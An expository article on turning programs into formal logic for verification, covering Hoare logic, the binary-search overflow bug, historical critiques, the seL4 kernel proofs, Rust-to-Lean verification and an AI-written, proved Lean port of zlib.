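# Translating programs and learned models into formal logic

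## What it means to turn a program into logic

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its makers want. A test shows how the program behaves on one input, while a proof can cover every input, including those nobody would think to try. But a proof applies only to logical statements, so somebody must first write down in logic what the program does and what it ought to do, and the proof is only as reliable as that translation. The same is true for learned components, which are parts of a system, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

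McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces the method to proofs about small programs by Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann, and credits Robert Floyd with the general form in 1967. Proofs about large working programs came much later. The successes listed in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) include CompCert, a verified compiler used for Airbus aircraft control systems, and verified cryptographic code in Firefox, Chrome and Android. CompCert has roughly 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of compiler code.

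### From statements to formulas

The usual notation goes back to *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), in which the British computer scientist Tony Hoare joined a piece of program to two assertions about its variables. Modern textbooks write the result as {P} S {R} and call it a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true before S runs, and S finishes, then R is true afterwards. P is the precondition and R is the postcondition.

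Substitution translates an assignment into logic by working backwards from the postcondition, the condition that must hold afterwards. If x ≤ 10 must hold after `x := x + 1`, replacing x in that postcondition with the right side of the assignment gives the condition that must hold beforehand, x + 1 ≤ 10, or x ≤ 9. Edsger Dijkstra later named such a formula the weakest precondition, meaning the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees the postcondition. For a sequence of assignments, the substitution starts with the last and works back to the first.

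An if-statement yields one formula for each branch. Consider

`if x < 0 then y := -x else y := x`

with the postcondition y ≥ 0. Substituting in each branch gives: if x < 0 then −x ≥ 0, and if x ≥ 0 then x ≥ 0. Both halves hold for every integer, so the program needs no precondition at all. By this point the program has dropped out and only a formula is left. A solver, which is a program that decides automatically whether a logical formula can be satisfied, can take over: one gives it the negation of the formula, and if nothing satisfies the negation, the formula always holds.

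Loops break this procedure. Nobody knows in advance how many passes a loop will make, so there is no last assignment to start from, and writing out one pass, then two, then three never ends. Hoare's answer was an assertion that each pass leaves true, now called an invariant. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

`r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r - y; q := 1 + q)`

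The invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Substituting backwards through the loop's two assignments gives x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q), which multiplies out to the same equation, so each pass preserves the invariant. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and the loop's condition y ≤ r is false, so the remainder r is smaller than the divisor y. Together those two facts define division with remainder.

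The equation x = r + y × q does not appear in the program, so somebody has to think of it, and most guesses fail. For example, "r ≤ x" stays true after every pass through the loop but is too weak to imply the result, and "q = 0" is true at the start but false after one pass.

The triple also doesn't establish that the program terminates, which needs a separate proof. If y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 forever, but the triple is still true because it specifies a result only if the program finishes. Hoare called this conditional guarantee necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

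### A valid proof and a wrong answer

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the stretch in which the item can lie. Each round computes the midpoint of two positions:

`mid := (lo + hi) / 2`

The assignment mid = (lo + hi) / 2 uses division that drops any fraction. The precondition is 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, and the postcondition is lo ≤ mid ≤ hi, which keeps the search inside the range being searched. Substituting (lo + hi) / 2 for mid turns the postcondition into lo ≤ (lo + hi) / 2 ≤ hi. Since lo ≤ hi, the sum lies between 2 × lo and 2 × hi, so half of it lies between lo and hi. Dropping a fraction cannot take the result below lo, because lo is a whole number. For example, with lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the sum is 3,500,000,000 and mid is 1,750,000,000.

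If the program uses 32-bit signed integers, the ordinary integer type in Java, the largest number it can store is 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds that, Java keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which here means subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296. The sum becomes −794,967,296 and mid becomes −397,483,648. No list has a position with that number, so the search crashes.

Every step of the proof is right. It is a proof about the integers of mathematics, and the machine was adding something else.

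In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) described a fault in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library. The fault had been there for about nine years when it broke someone's program. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained the same faulty line, in a program that Bentley had proved correct and then tested. The fault appears only in lists of about a billion elements or more, which nobody expected in the 1980s.

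Hoare had seen the general problem in 1969. He described three ways in which a computer might treat a number that is too large, and noted that many laws of arithmetic hold under all three. His own treatment covered only numbers from zero upwards. Carried over to signed 32-bit integers, the three rules give these results for the example:

| Treatment of a sum that is too large | lo + hi | mid | Is lo ≤ mid ≤ hi? |
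|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (mathematical integers) | 3,500,000,000 | 1,750,000,000 | Yes |
| Wraparound | −794,967,296 | −397,483,648 | No |
| Stay at the maximum | 2,147,483,647 | 1,073,741,823 | No |
| No result, the program never completes | none | none | The triple holds, since the program never finishes |

One fix is to make the formula describe the machine's addition. The proof then fails unless the precondition also contains lo + hi ≤ 2,147,483,647. Another is to change the program to compute `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, in which no intermediate value exceeds hi. In the example, the difference is 500,000,000 and half of it is 250,000,000, so mid is 1,750,000,000 both on paper and in the machine. Bloch's first fix for the C language still contained an addition that could overflow, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader wrote in. The if-statement above also overflows for one input, −2,147,483,648,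 because its positive counterpart does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer.

### Formal model, specification, environment assumptions

Three things have to be written in logic before a proof can start. The formal model describes the program or system, and the proof is about this description. The specification states what the system is required to do. The environment assumptions are whatever the proof takes for granted about inputs, libraries, hardware and surroundings.

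In the midpoint example, the formal model is the equation mid = (lo + hi) / 2 over the integers, the specification is lo ≤ mid ≤ hi, and the only stated assumption is 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi. The failure can be blamed either on the formal model, for using the wrong addition, or on a missing assumption about size. *A survey of binary search* recounts a similar disagreement among programmers after Bloch's article, in which some placed the bug in the algorithm and others in the integer type. Either way, the translation was not faithful, because the formal model and the running system did not agree in every respect that the specification covers.

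Machines can do much of the checking of a formal model if the programming language has a formal semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what every construct does when it runs. A tool can then derive the formulas from the program text, and people can prove properties of the tool. They have to test by experiment whether the semantics matches real compilers and chips.

The specification is harder to check because it must be compared with what people intend. Brun and colleagues give the example of sorting, where a formal specification requires the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. A solver can detect that a specification is contradictory or that every program meets it, but it can't check the specification against an intention that nobody wrote down. The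 blog Computational Complexity (2021) describes this as a real difference from mathematics, where it is usually clear what one wants to prove.

The people who install and run the system are responsible for checking environment assumptions. They can take measurements, read the hardware's documentation, or add a check that rejects any input outside the assumed range. These assumptions can also become false over time. When Bentley wrote, it was safe to assume that no list had a billion elements, but by 2006 such lists were common at Google.

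The trusted base is everything a proof relies on that has not itself been proved correct. It normally includes the language's semantics, the compiler, the chip, and the software that checks the proof. Hoare hoped to shrink it by proving the compiler and the hardware correct too, until confidence was "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Part of that has come true. A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs that a small checker verifies, and a retrospective column in Communications of the ACM cites the small logical core of one of them, Isabelle, as a reason to trust its proofs. The column gives less reason for confidence in hardware. Proofs about machine code usually rely on the processor's published instruction set, but the Spectre and Meltdown attacks extracted secrets through effects inside the chip that the instruction set does not describe.

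### The arguments of 1979 and 1988

Two well-known criticisms of verification concern this gap between formal objects and everything else. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues hear, referee, restate, generalise and use its proof, finding errors along the way. They argued that proofs about programs get no such scrutiny because they are long, shallow and dull, and nobody will read them. They added that a one-line change can alter a program beyond recognition, so an old proof lends little support to the next version.

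Their paper also makes a short logical argument that has held up better. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so somewhere between them there must be an informal step. Their extreme example of a requirement was the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, with different ones for uphill and downhill. They also pointed out that a proof is a real check only if the program and specification have independent origins, but in practice people adjust each to fit the other.

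Pomerantz (1979), a manager of business computing, thanked the paper's three authors in *Letter to the Editor* for explaining why he need not look for formal proofs. According to Computational Complexity, the field lost both funding and students because of the paper. Leslie Lamport, looking back on his own *Letter to the Editor* of the same year, says the three made excellent observations but objects that they offered a false choice between engineering without any verification and a view of verification that only its most naive proponents held.

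The argument about readers is now much weaker because a machine can check the dull steps, so colleagues can scrutinize the checker and the statement of the theorem instead. McCarthy (1985) had already made the related point that one can finish debugging a proof, whereas no feasible number of successful test runs establishes that a program is correct. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier given a real-life program would never return the message "VERIFIED", but CompCert is a counterexample. Going from requirement to specification is still an informal step.

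In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that complete verification of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove things about it. But a program running on a computer causes physical events, which can be known only empirically, so a proof cannot rule out failures such as a faulty transistor.

Those who replied conceded more than their tone suggested. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) collects several of the replies. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that, at the level of logic gates, the difference between a circuit and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that anyone who refuses to reason from one to the other must give up physics as well. Dobson and Randell held that a proof is evidence that a program will run correctly, but that it rules out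 only certain kinds of error. In a mailing-list message, *Fetzer* (2019), Ladkin observed that any program, physical or not, can trivially be proved to meet a specification equivalent to "true". This refutes the claim of impossibility, but only for specifications that place no requirements on the program.

Barwise argued that both sides kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. A theorem is about the model, and it applies to the world to the extent that the model fits. That fit normally can't be proved, because a proof can only connect one formal statement to another. To prove that a chip matches its description, for example, somebody must first represent the chip as a formula, and the proof doesn't establish that the formula matches the chip. Nor can a proof establish that a specification captures what people want. One can derive a detailed specification from a more general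 one, but somebody has to read the most general one and agree that it is what they wanted. Hähnle's *Program and Code* proposes calling the mathematical object a "program" and what executes "code" to keep the two distinct.

Barwise did not think this was a fatal problem, since all applied mathematics shares it and models of computers are better than most. He was more worried about models of the surroundings. He wrote that many bugs come from situations and uses nobody foresaw, and that modeling the user is much harder than modeling the solar system. His article unintentionally illustrated the problem by quoting Hoare's claim that all the consequences of executing a program follow from its text, but leaving out the words "in any given environment", as a reader, Richard Dudley, wrote in to point out.

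### Which way the formal model errs

A formal model can differ from the running system and still support a useful proof, depending on the direction of the error. Each possible run can be represented as a trace, the list of states the system passes through. Model checking automatically searches for violations of a specification. In the traditional account of this method, as Cousot describes it, a program is correct if the specification allows every one of its traces. The verifier, however, examines the traces of the formal model.

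A formal model is an over-approximation if it contains all of the program's real traces and some that the program cannot produce. If the model has no bad traces, neither does the program, so a proof that nothing bad happens in the model also holds for the program. A counterexample, however, may be a trace that the program cannot produce. Suppose a tool tracks only the range of each variable, and x lies between 0 and 10. For `y := x - x`, the tool can conclude only that y lies between −10 and 10. This is enough to prove that y ≤ 10, but when checking whether y is always 0, the tool raises an alarm about values such as 7, which can never occur.

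An under-approximation contains only real traces, but not all of them. Its counterexamples are therefore genuine, but its proofs cover only the behaviour it includes. A tool that follows each loop for at most ten passes works this way, and testing effectively does too. An under-approximation can, however, prove that the system can reach a given state, because any trace that reaches it is real. A trace in an over-approximation doesn't prove this, since the system may be unable to produce it.

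In the worst case, a formal model includes traces the program cannot produce and omits traces it can, so neither proofs nor counterexamples carry over without further argument. The integer version of the midpoint program does both. For the two large inputs, it contains a run ending in 1,750,000,000, which the machine never produces, and lacks the run ending in −397,483,648, which the machine does produce. If we assume that lo + hi ≤ 2,147,483,647, the model and the program agree exactly, and the old proof holds for every input that satisfies the assumption.

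### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even with a perfect formal model, a verifier is limited in what it can do automatically. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that when a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

The proof shows that a decider for the property could also be used to decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. We assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property (if it has it, we argue about the opposite property instead), and we pick some program K that has the property. To find out whether a program A halts on an input i, we write a new program that first runs A on i and then behaves like K. If A halts on i, the new program computes what K computes, so it has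 the property. Otherwise, the new program runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. Applying the decider to the new program would therefore show whether A halts on i.

The theorem also implies that no tool can find, for every correct program, invariants that a checker can confirm. If one could, we could run it alongside a search for failing inputs. The tool would finish on every correct program and the search would finish on every incorrect one, so together they would decide whether any program is correct, which the theorem rules out.

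The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program, such as Hoare's division or CompCert. The theorem also does not apply to restricted classes of program such as computations of fixed length on numbers of fixed size, which include many trained neural networks. Questions about these programs can always be decided in principle, and the obstacle is the time and memory required.

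A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true of what it analyses. A sound verifier can exist for any programming language, as long as it may sometimes return "unknown". Sound verifiers usually over-approximate a program's behaviour, which can cause false alarms. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a tool that returned "unknown" for every program would be sound. Its usefulness depends on how often it reaches a verdict on the programs that people actually write.

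## How the C code of the seL4 kernel was translated

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is small enough to verify because it is a microkernel, which provides only a few mechanisms, such as threads, memory protection and message passing, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a proof in Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle for higher-order logic, that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C follow a specification written in logic. To their knowledge, it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, the carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its electric cars since 2024.

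### Why C resists translation

The official C standard defines the language in English prose and leaves gaps on purpose so that compilers for different machines can produce fast code. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein describe two further difficulties: systems programmers have to violate the standard deliberately, and compilers rarely implement it precisely.

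Undefined behaviour is the widest gap. Java wraps a sum that is too large, and C does the same for unsigned integers, which start at zero. But the C standard places no requirements on a program whose signed arithmetic overflows, so a compiler may assume that overflow never happens. Greenaway, Lim and colleagues give an example in *Don’t Sweat the Small Stuff*: GCC 4.7, a widely used compiler, simplifies `s + 1 > s` to true. On a chip that wraps, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives a negative number, so the comparison is false. A formal model that described the chip's addition perfectly would therefore be wrong about the compiled program.

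Pointers cause a different problem. A pointer is a memory address, and C lets a program do arithmetic on addresses or treat the same bytes first as one type and then as another. Kernels need this freedom because they hand out raw memory and later reuse it for other kinds of object. But it breaks the simple substitution rule for assignments. The assignment `x := x + 1` changes only x, while a write through a pointer p may change anything whose bytes overlap with p's target, and the program text often doesn't show what overlaps.

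C also does not specify the order of evaluation in many expressions. In `f() + g()`, the compiler may call either function first. If both functions change the same global variable, two standard-conforming compilers can produce different results.

### A smaller C and a literal parser

Klein and colleagues avoided some of these problems by restricting the language. The kernel's programmers did not use `goto`, unions, calls through function pointers, or `switch` cases that run on into the next case. They also did not take the address of a local variable, which was the most far-reaching restriction because C programmers often use such addresses to return large results. This restriction lets the logic keep local variables separate from the memory that pointers reach, so a write through a pointer never changes a local variable. When an expression contains several function calls, the functions must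 have no side effects, so that the order of the calls makes no difference. Isabelle proves automatically that they have none.

A parser by Michael Norrish reads the restricted C and writes it out in Isabelle/HOL as a program in Simpl, a small language with a formal semantics. Nobody has verified the parser, so its output stays as close to the source as possible. Greenaway and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers:

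```
int max(int a, int b) {
  if (a < b) return b;
  return a;
}
```

With shortened names, the Simpl version looks like this:

```
TRY
  IF a < b THEN result := b; reason := Return; THROW
  ELSE SKIP;
  result := a; reason := Return; THROW;
  GUARD false
CATCH SKIP
```

Simpl has no `return`, so the parser translates it into code that stores the result and throws an exception, which skips the rest of the function body. At the end of the body is a guard with the condition `false`, which a run reaches only if it has not returned a value. A run fails if it reaches a guard whose condition does not hold, so the proof has to show that no run reaches this one.

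Guards are also how the translation handles undefined behaviour. For a signed sum a + b, the parser inserts the condition

−2³¹ ≤ a + b ≤ 2³¹ − 1

where a + b is the sum in ordinary mathematics. It inserts similar conditions against division by zero and against null or misaligned pointers. The formal model never has to describe what happens after an overflow, because whoever does the proof must show that none occurs.

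At its lowest level, the model represents memory as a function from 32-bit addresses to bytes, with no types. Further definitions specify how four bytes encode an `unsigned int` and how the fields of a structure are laid out. The model also records which type each address currently holds, but this record exists only in the logic, not in the running kernel. If two pointers are valid for different types, a theorem guarantees that their targets don't overlap, so most of the proof can treat memory as a collection of separate typed objects. The proof returns to the byte level where the kernel turns free memory into a new object.

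Types can't separate two objects of the same type, such as two threads waiting in one queue. For these the team needed invariants, for example that every backward link in a doubly linked list points to the right element. Such an invariant takes a lot of work to prove because any pointer write anywhere in the kernel might break it, so the proof has to cover code unrelated to the list. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants.

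### Three descriptions of one kernel

The kernel has three descriptions, and the C program is the lowest. The highest is the abstract specification, which defines what each system call does but not how. The middle one is the executable specification, which defines the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote a prototype in the functional language Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle to produce the executable specification. Programmers then rewrote the prototype by hand in C for speed.

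The scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, is defined differently at each level. The abstract specification lets it choose any runnable thread or the idle thread. The executable specification searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority. The C code does the same search using arrays and pointers.

An error in the C parser could make the theorem false for the real kernel. The Haskell translator is less critical. A mistake there would do little harm, since the theorem is about the definitions in Isabelle and nobody runs the Haskell prototype as a product.

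Refinement connects the levels. A relation R states which abstract state a matches which concrete state c. The proof must show, for every kind of step:

if R(a, c) holds and the concrete system can go from c to c′, then the abstract system can go from a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds.

Applying this repeatedly from matching initial states gives every run of the C model a matching run of the abstract specification. The abstract specification therefore over-approximates the C model, so any Hoare triple proved about the specification also holds for the C model. The team also showed that no guard ever fails and that every system call terminates, which an ordinary Hoare triple does not guarantee.

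Confidentiality doesn't carry over to the C code as easily. C code that chose the next thread based on a password would still refine the abstract scheduler, because the specification allows any of those choices. Confidentiality therefore needed a separate proof, which came later.

The model also over-approximates the behavior of user programs and hardware. User programs may change any memory they can access in any way, so the theorem covers both malicious and faulty programs. Most hardware operations may return any value and change their own device's state arbitrarily, so the proof needs few assumptions about the hardware.

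### What the proof cost and what it found

| Description | Original code | Lines in Isabelle | Lines of proof linking it to the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | none | 4,900 | none |
| Executable specification | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 13,000 | 110,000 |
| C implementation | 8,700 lines of C | 15,000 | 55,000 |

The proof came to 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated proofs. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Roughly nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, leaving 11 for seL4 itself. Most of the hard thinking concerned the kernel's design. The step from the abstract to the executable specification took eight person-years, with 80 percent of the effort going into invariants, and the step from there to C took less than three.

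The first step led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes related to bugs, such as missing checks on user input. Before the main work of verifying the C code began, student projects and a port to Intel chips had found 16 defects in it. The proof then revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or code that nobody had updated after a change. In one case, the interrupt controller used 0xFF to indicate that there was no interrupt, but the code checked for NULL. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

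seL4's program and specification did not have the independent origins that De Millo and colleagues had asked for. Programmers wrote the C from the executable specification, and the team changed the specifications during the C proof, 44 times merely to make it easier. A misconception present at all three levels would survive. The proof was still a good way to catch mistakes in getting from one level to the next, as the 144 defects show. Klein and colleagues accept that the code may share the specification's bugs, but point out that the abstract specification is a third of the length of the C in the same notation, and simpler to reason about.

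De Millo and colleagues had also doubted that proofs would survive changes to a program. For seL4, the effort of re-proving depended on the change. Local optimisations took work roughly proportional to their size, and a new system call that combined existing ones took less than a week. But a new kind of access right, which the kernel creates and deletes as it runs, took about a person-year even though it affected less than 5 percent of the code, because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. The proofs have nevertheless stayed up to date with the kernel, and Heiser puts them at well over a million lines.

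### From literal C to readable functions

Much of the labour in a proof about C concerns the mechanics of the language. Greenaway and colleagues estimate that a quarter of seL4's 30,000-line proof library deals with machine arithmetic. Their tool AutoCorres, which came after the original proof, takes the parser's output and produces a simpler function. For the example above it gives:

`max′ a b ≡ if a < b then b else a`

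AutoCorres also produces an Isabelle proof that the literal version refines this one. A bug in the tool can make AutoCorres fail, but it cannot make Isabelle accept a false theorem. The parser, which runs first, has no such safeguard.

The midpoint of a binary search shows what the tool does with numbers. The C line is

`unsigned int m = (l + r) / 2;`

and the goal is to show that if l < r, then l ≤ m < r. For natural numbers Isabelle proves this without help. For 32-bit words the goal is false unless l + r < 2³², and even with that condition, three experienced verification engineers needed a median of 10 minutes to prove it. AutoCorres returns the natural-number version together with the condition l + r ≤ 2³² − 1, which the engineer must prove wherever the line runs. This is the precondition whose absence caused the fault in Java's library. AutoCorres finds it by applying translation rules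 that Isabelle has already checked.

For signed numbers, the parser's guards already contain the necessary conditions. Some unsigned code relies on wraparound, so engineers can switch the conversion off for individual functions. AutoCorres can also replace the byte-level memory with separate, more abstract heaps, so that an algorithm's proof doesn't have to deal with byte encodings.

### Checking the compiled kernel

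The translation covers the C source, but the machine runs a binary. Even if GCC has no bugs, its interpretation of C may differ from the parser's. Compiling seL4 with the verified compiler CompCert would not have ruled out such a difference, because CompCert has its own formal semantics of C in another proof assistant, and the two semantics might disagree where a kernel departs from the standard. Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4’s Binary Verification Story*, also cites the loss of speed compared with GCC as a reason against CompCert.

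Sewell and colleagues instead checked the compiler's output, a method called translation validation. They started from the same Isabelle text as the earlier proofs and converted each C function into a graph of assignments, branches and calls. They then used a decompiler to turn the machine code into logic, based on a detailed formal semantics of the ARM instruction set that its developers had tested against real chips. Each time it runs, the decompiler also proves that its result matches that semantics. Finally, they converted this logic into a graph of the same kind.

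For each pair of functions, the tool uses a solver to check whether equal inputs can lead to different outputs. If the solver shows that they cannot, the machine code refines the C. For loops, the tool also looks for a point in the C loop and a point in the machine-code loop that the two runs reach in step, then proves by induction that their variables match at every visit. The guards are useful as assumptions here. For example, GCC may have optimised the code on the assumption that signed arithmetic never overflows, and the earlier proof has shown that it never does in seL4.

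A successful check removes both the parser and GCC from the trusted base. The properties proved about the parser's output then hold for the binary, even if the parser or GCC implements the C standard incorrectly.

At GCC's first optimisation level, the tool proved 234 of 260 function pairs. The other 26 comprised 21 hardware operations that the earlier proof had also left out, three start-up functions with nested loops, and two functions from an optional fast path. At the second level, seL4's usual setting, the tool proved 145 of 225 pairs. Eighteen attempts failed outright, mostly because GCC had restructured loops. The kernel runs 15 to 20 percent slower at the first level than at the second, depending on the system call.

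Comparing the translation with the binary revealed no compiler bugs, but it did reveal places where the formal model was wrong about C as GCC compiles it. The parser took enumeration types to be 32 bits wide, while GCC used the shortest type that fitted, so the team changed the source to fix the width. The 2009 proof had also ignored the strict-aliasing rule, which lets a compiler assume that no address is in use with two incompatible types at once. The team added the rule to the guards, and the old proof needed almost no changes. They had to exempt a routine that fills memory one word at a time, because it breaks the rule. Sewell and colleagues considered none of the mismatches serious, but the best-known proof about C code had relied on a slightly unfaithful translation for four years.

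Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the binary check for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors, but not for 64-bit Arm. The tool also needs maintenance. In September 2025, Spinale's rewrite of it was unfinished, and he listed changes to seL4 and progress in GCC among the things the tool still had to catch up with.

### What the seL4 proofs still assume

The seL4 project lists its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs still depend on the main assumptions of 2009, except that the compiler no longer has to be trusted where the binary check applies.

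| Assumption | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker are correct | Gone on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, with suitable compiler settings |
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM) | Remains |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a valid initial state | Remains, though an earlier version has a proof down to an executable specification |
| The kernel manages caches and the address-translation buffer correctly | Remains, with manual review |
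| The chip behaves as the formal model predicts | Remains; formal instruction-set definitions exist, but nothing guarantees that chips match them |
| Devices that access memory directly do not overwrite the kernel | Remains |
| The model contains every channel through which secrets could leak | Known to be false for timing; work continues |

The model also treats the memory the kernel accesses as flat, although these accesses pass through address translation. The team proved conditions that justify this, but Isabelle does not check that their list of conditions is complete, so the flat memory model is still partly an assumption.

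The confidentiality proof does not rule out that an attacker could learn a secret from how long an operation takes. Designers of cars and aircraft also need to know the longest time a kernel call can take. Researchers established such bounds for an older Arm processor, but the analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. According to Heiser, his group has recently redone it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

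The proofs now also show that seL4 can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the company Proofcraft has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. One difficulty in that work, Barry (2026) explains, is that the contents of floating-point units and virtual processors can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches from one program to another. All the proofs still apply only to a single processor core. Heiser expects the proof of the version for mixed real-time systems in 2027.

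### Rust and pure functions

Using a different programming language, such as Rust, can remove much of the memory problem before verification starts. In Rust, every value has one owner. A function can take a mutable borrow, which is a temporary right to change a value, and no other part of the program may read or change that value until the borrow ends. The compiler rejects ordinary Rust code that breaks this rule.

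The tool Aeneas uses the rule to translate Rust into pure functions, which compute a result from their arguments and change nothing else. Since nobody else can see the value during a mutable borrow, a function that changes it in place is equivalent to one that takes the old value and returns the new one. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, a post of July 2026, gives an example from SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. The Rust function

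`fn ntt(&mut [u16; 256])`

changes an array of 256 numbers in place. In the proof assistant Lean it becomes, slightly simplified,

`ntt : Array U16 256 → Result (Array U16 256)`

The Lean version contains no addresses or bytes, so nobody has to prove that the function doesn't change the rest of memory. `Result` allows for the Rust program stopping with an error, for instance because an array index is out of bounds.

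The function computes the number-theoretic transform, a step in ML-KEM, a cryptographic standard designed to withstand quantum computers. The specification is a Lean version of the published standard, close enough to compare line by line, and people can also run it on official test data. The theorem states that if the array represents a valid polynomial, `ntt` returns the representation of the specification's result. Microsoft has released complete proofs for its ML-KEM and SHA-3 code. AI agents wrote many of the proof steps, and Lean checked them. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar route for other production cryptography, using either Aeneas or a translator called Hax.

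The comparison with seL4 makes Rust look somewhat better than it should, because cryptographic functions mostly transform arrays, which suits single ownership well. A kernel recycles raw memory and keeps lists whose elements point to each other, and ordinary Rust makes both difficult.

Even in SymCrypt, some code is not translated automatically. Functions that handle raw pointers or call special processor instructions need separate models. People write some of these models directly in Lean and review them. They write others in Rust, test them against the hardware documentation and then translate them. An error in a hand-written model would have the same effect as an error in seL4's machine assumptions. The Rust compiler also produces different code for different processors, so the toolchain translates the program once for each processor and merges the results.

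Microsoft describes no counterpart to seL4's binary check. Aeneas works from an intermediate form inside the Rust compiler, so Aeneas and everything the compiler does after that point must be trusted. For users who need C, Microsoft plans to generate it from the verified Rust with Eurydice, which adds another translation. Leaks through timing and similar effects depend on the compiled code and the chip, and Microsoft looks for them separately by analysing the binary with Revizor.

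## Bugs found outside the proof of lean-zip

The seL4 team had to define C in logic before they could prove anything about their kernel. A program written in Lean doesn't need this step, because Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and a Lean function is already a mathematical object that can appear in a theorem. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes an experiment that applied this approach to zlib, a widely used C compression library. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had the AI model Claude rewrite zlib in Lean and prove theorems about the result, lean-zip. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and got little human guidance.

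Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method it uses. DEFLATE replaces repeated stretches of data with references to earlier copies and gives frequent symbols short bit patterns. This version passed zlib's test suite, and Claude then stated and proved its main properties. In February 2026, work continued on a faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one.

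With shortened names, the main theorem is:

`size data < 1024 × 1024 × 1024 → decompress (compress data level) = ok data`

For every compression level and every input smaller than one gibibyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. The `ok` means that decompression succeeded rather than ending in an error.

The size limit comes from the proof, not from the zlib format. Lean normally lets people reason about a function's definition only if the function always terminates. One way to guarantee termination is to give the function a number, known as fuel, that decreases at every step, and to stop the function when the number reaches zero. The proof must then show that the fuel never runs out too early, and Claude set the input limit low enough to prove this. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. The theorem doesn't cover larger inputs, which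 the program may or may not handle correctly.

### A specification that copying would satisfy

Suppose someone replaced lean-zip's two functions with these:

```
compress data level := data
decompress data := ok data
```

`compress` and `decompress` both copy their input. Substituting the definitions turns `decompress (compress data level)` into `decompress data` and then into `ok data`, so the main theorem holds without any size limit, even though the data is never made smaller.

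The theorem rules out losing information. If two inputs had the same compressed form, decompressing it would have to return both, so the inputs must be equal. A specification that also required the output to always be shorter than the input would be impossible to meet. There are 256ⁿ inputs of n bytes but only (256ⁿ − 1)/255 shorter byte arrays, so some inputs would have to share an output. A limit on how much longer the output may be than the input is achievable, but copying the input would meet it too.

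The theorem covers decompression only of data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but files from other programs matter more to users. The theorem would still hold if lean-zip used a format that no other program could read, or if it returned the wrong output for a valid file made by the C library. It also doesn't cover damaged or malicious input.

De Moura reports that Claude also proved the round-trip result for raw DEFLATE data and for gzip, which wraps DEFLATE data in a header and a checksum. A blog post of April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, also lists Huffman codes, which are short bit patterns, and the CRC32 checksum among the parts with proofs. But De Moura relies on the test suite, not a proof, for agreement with the original zlib, and he says the tests confirmed that the two programs behave alike. The suite would catch the copying functions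 but might miss a subtler departure from the format.

Proving that a program agrees with a format requires writing the format in logic. Senjak (2018) did this for DEFLATE in the proof assistant Coq, translating the English standard into formal definitions and testing them, and also proved that a compression algorithm was the inverse of decompression. Such a specification rules out a compressor that only copies its input, because a DEFLATE file must consist of blocks with headers. A compressor could still store the data uncompressed in those blocks, as the format allows, but every other DEFLATE program could read the file.

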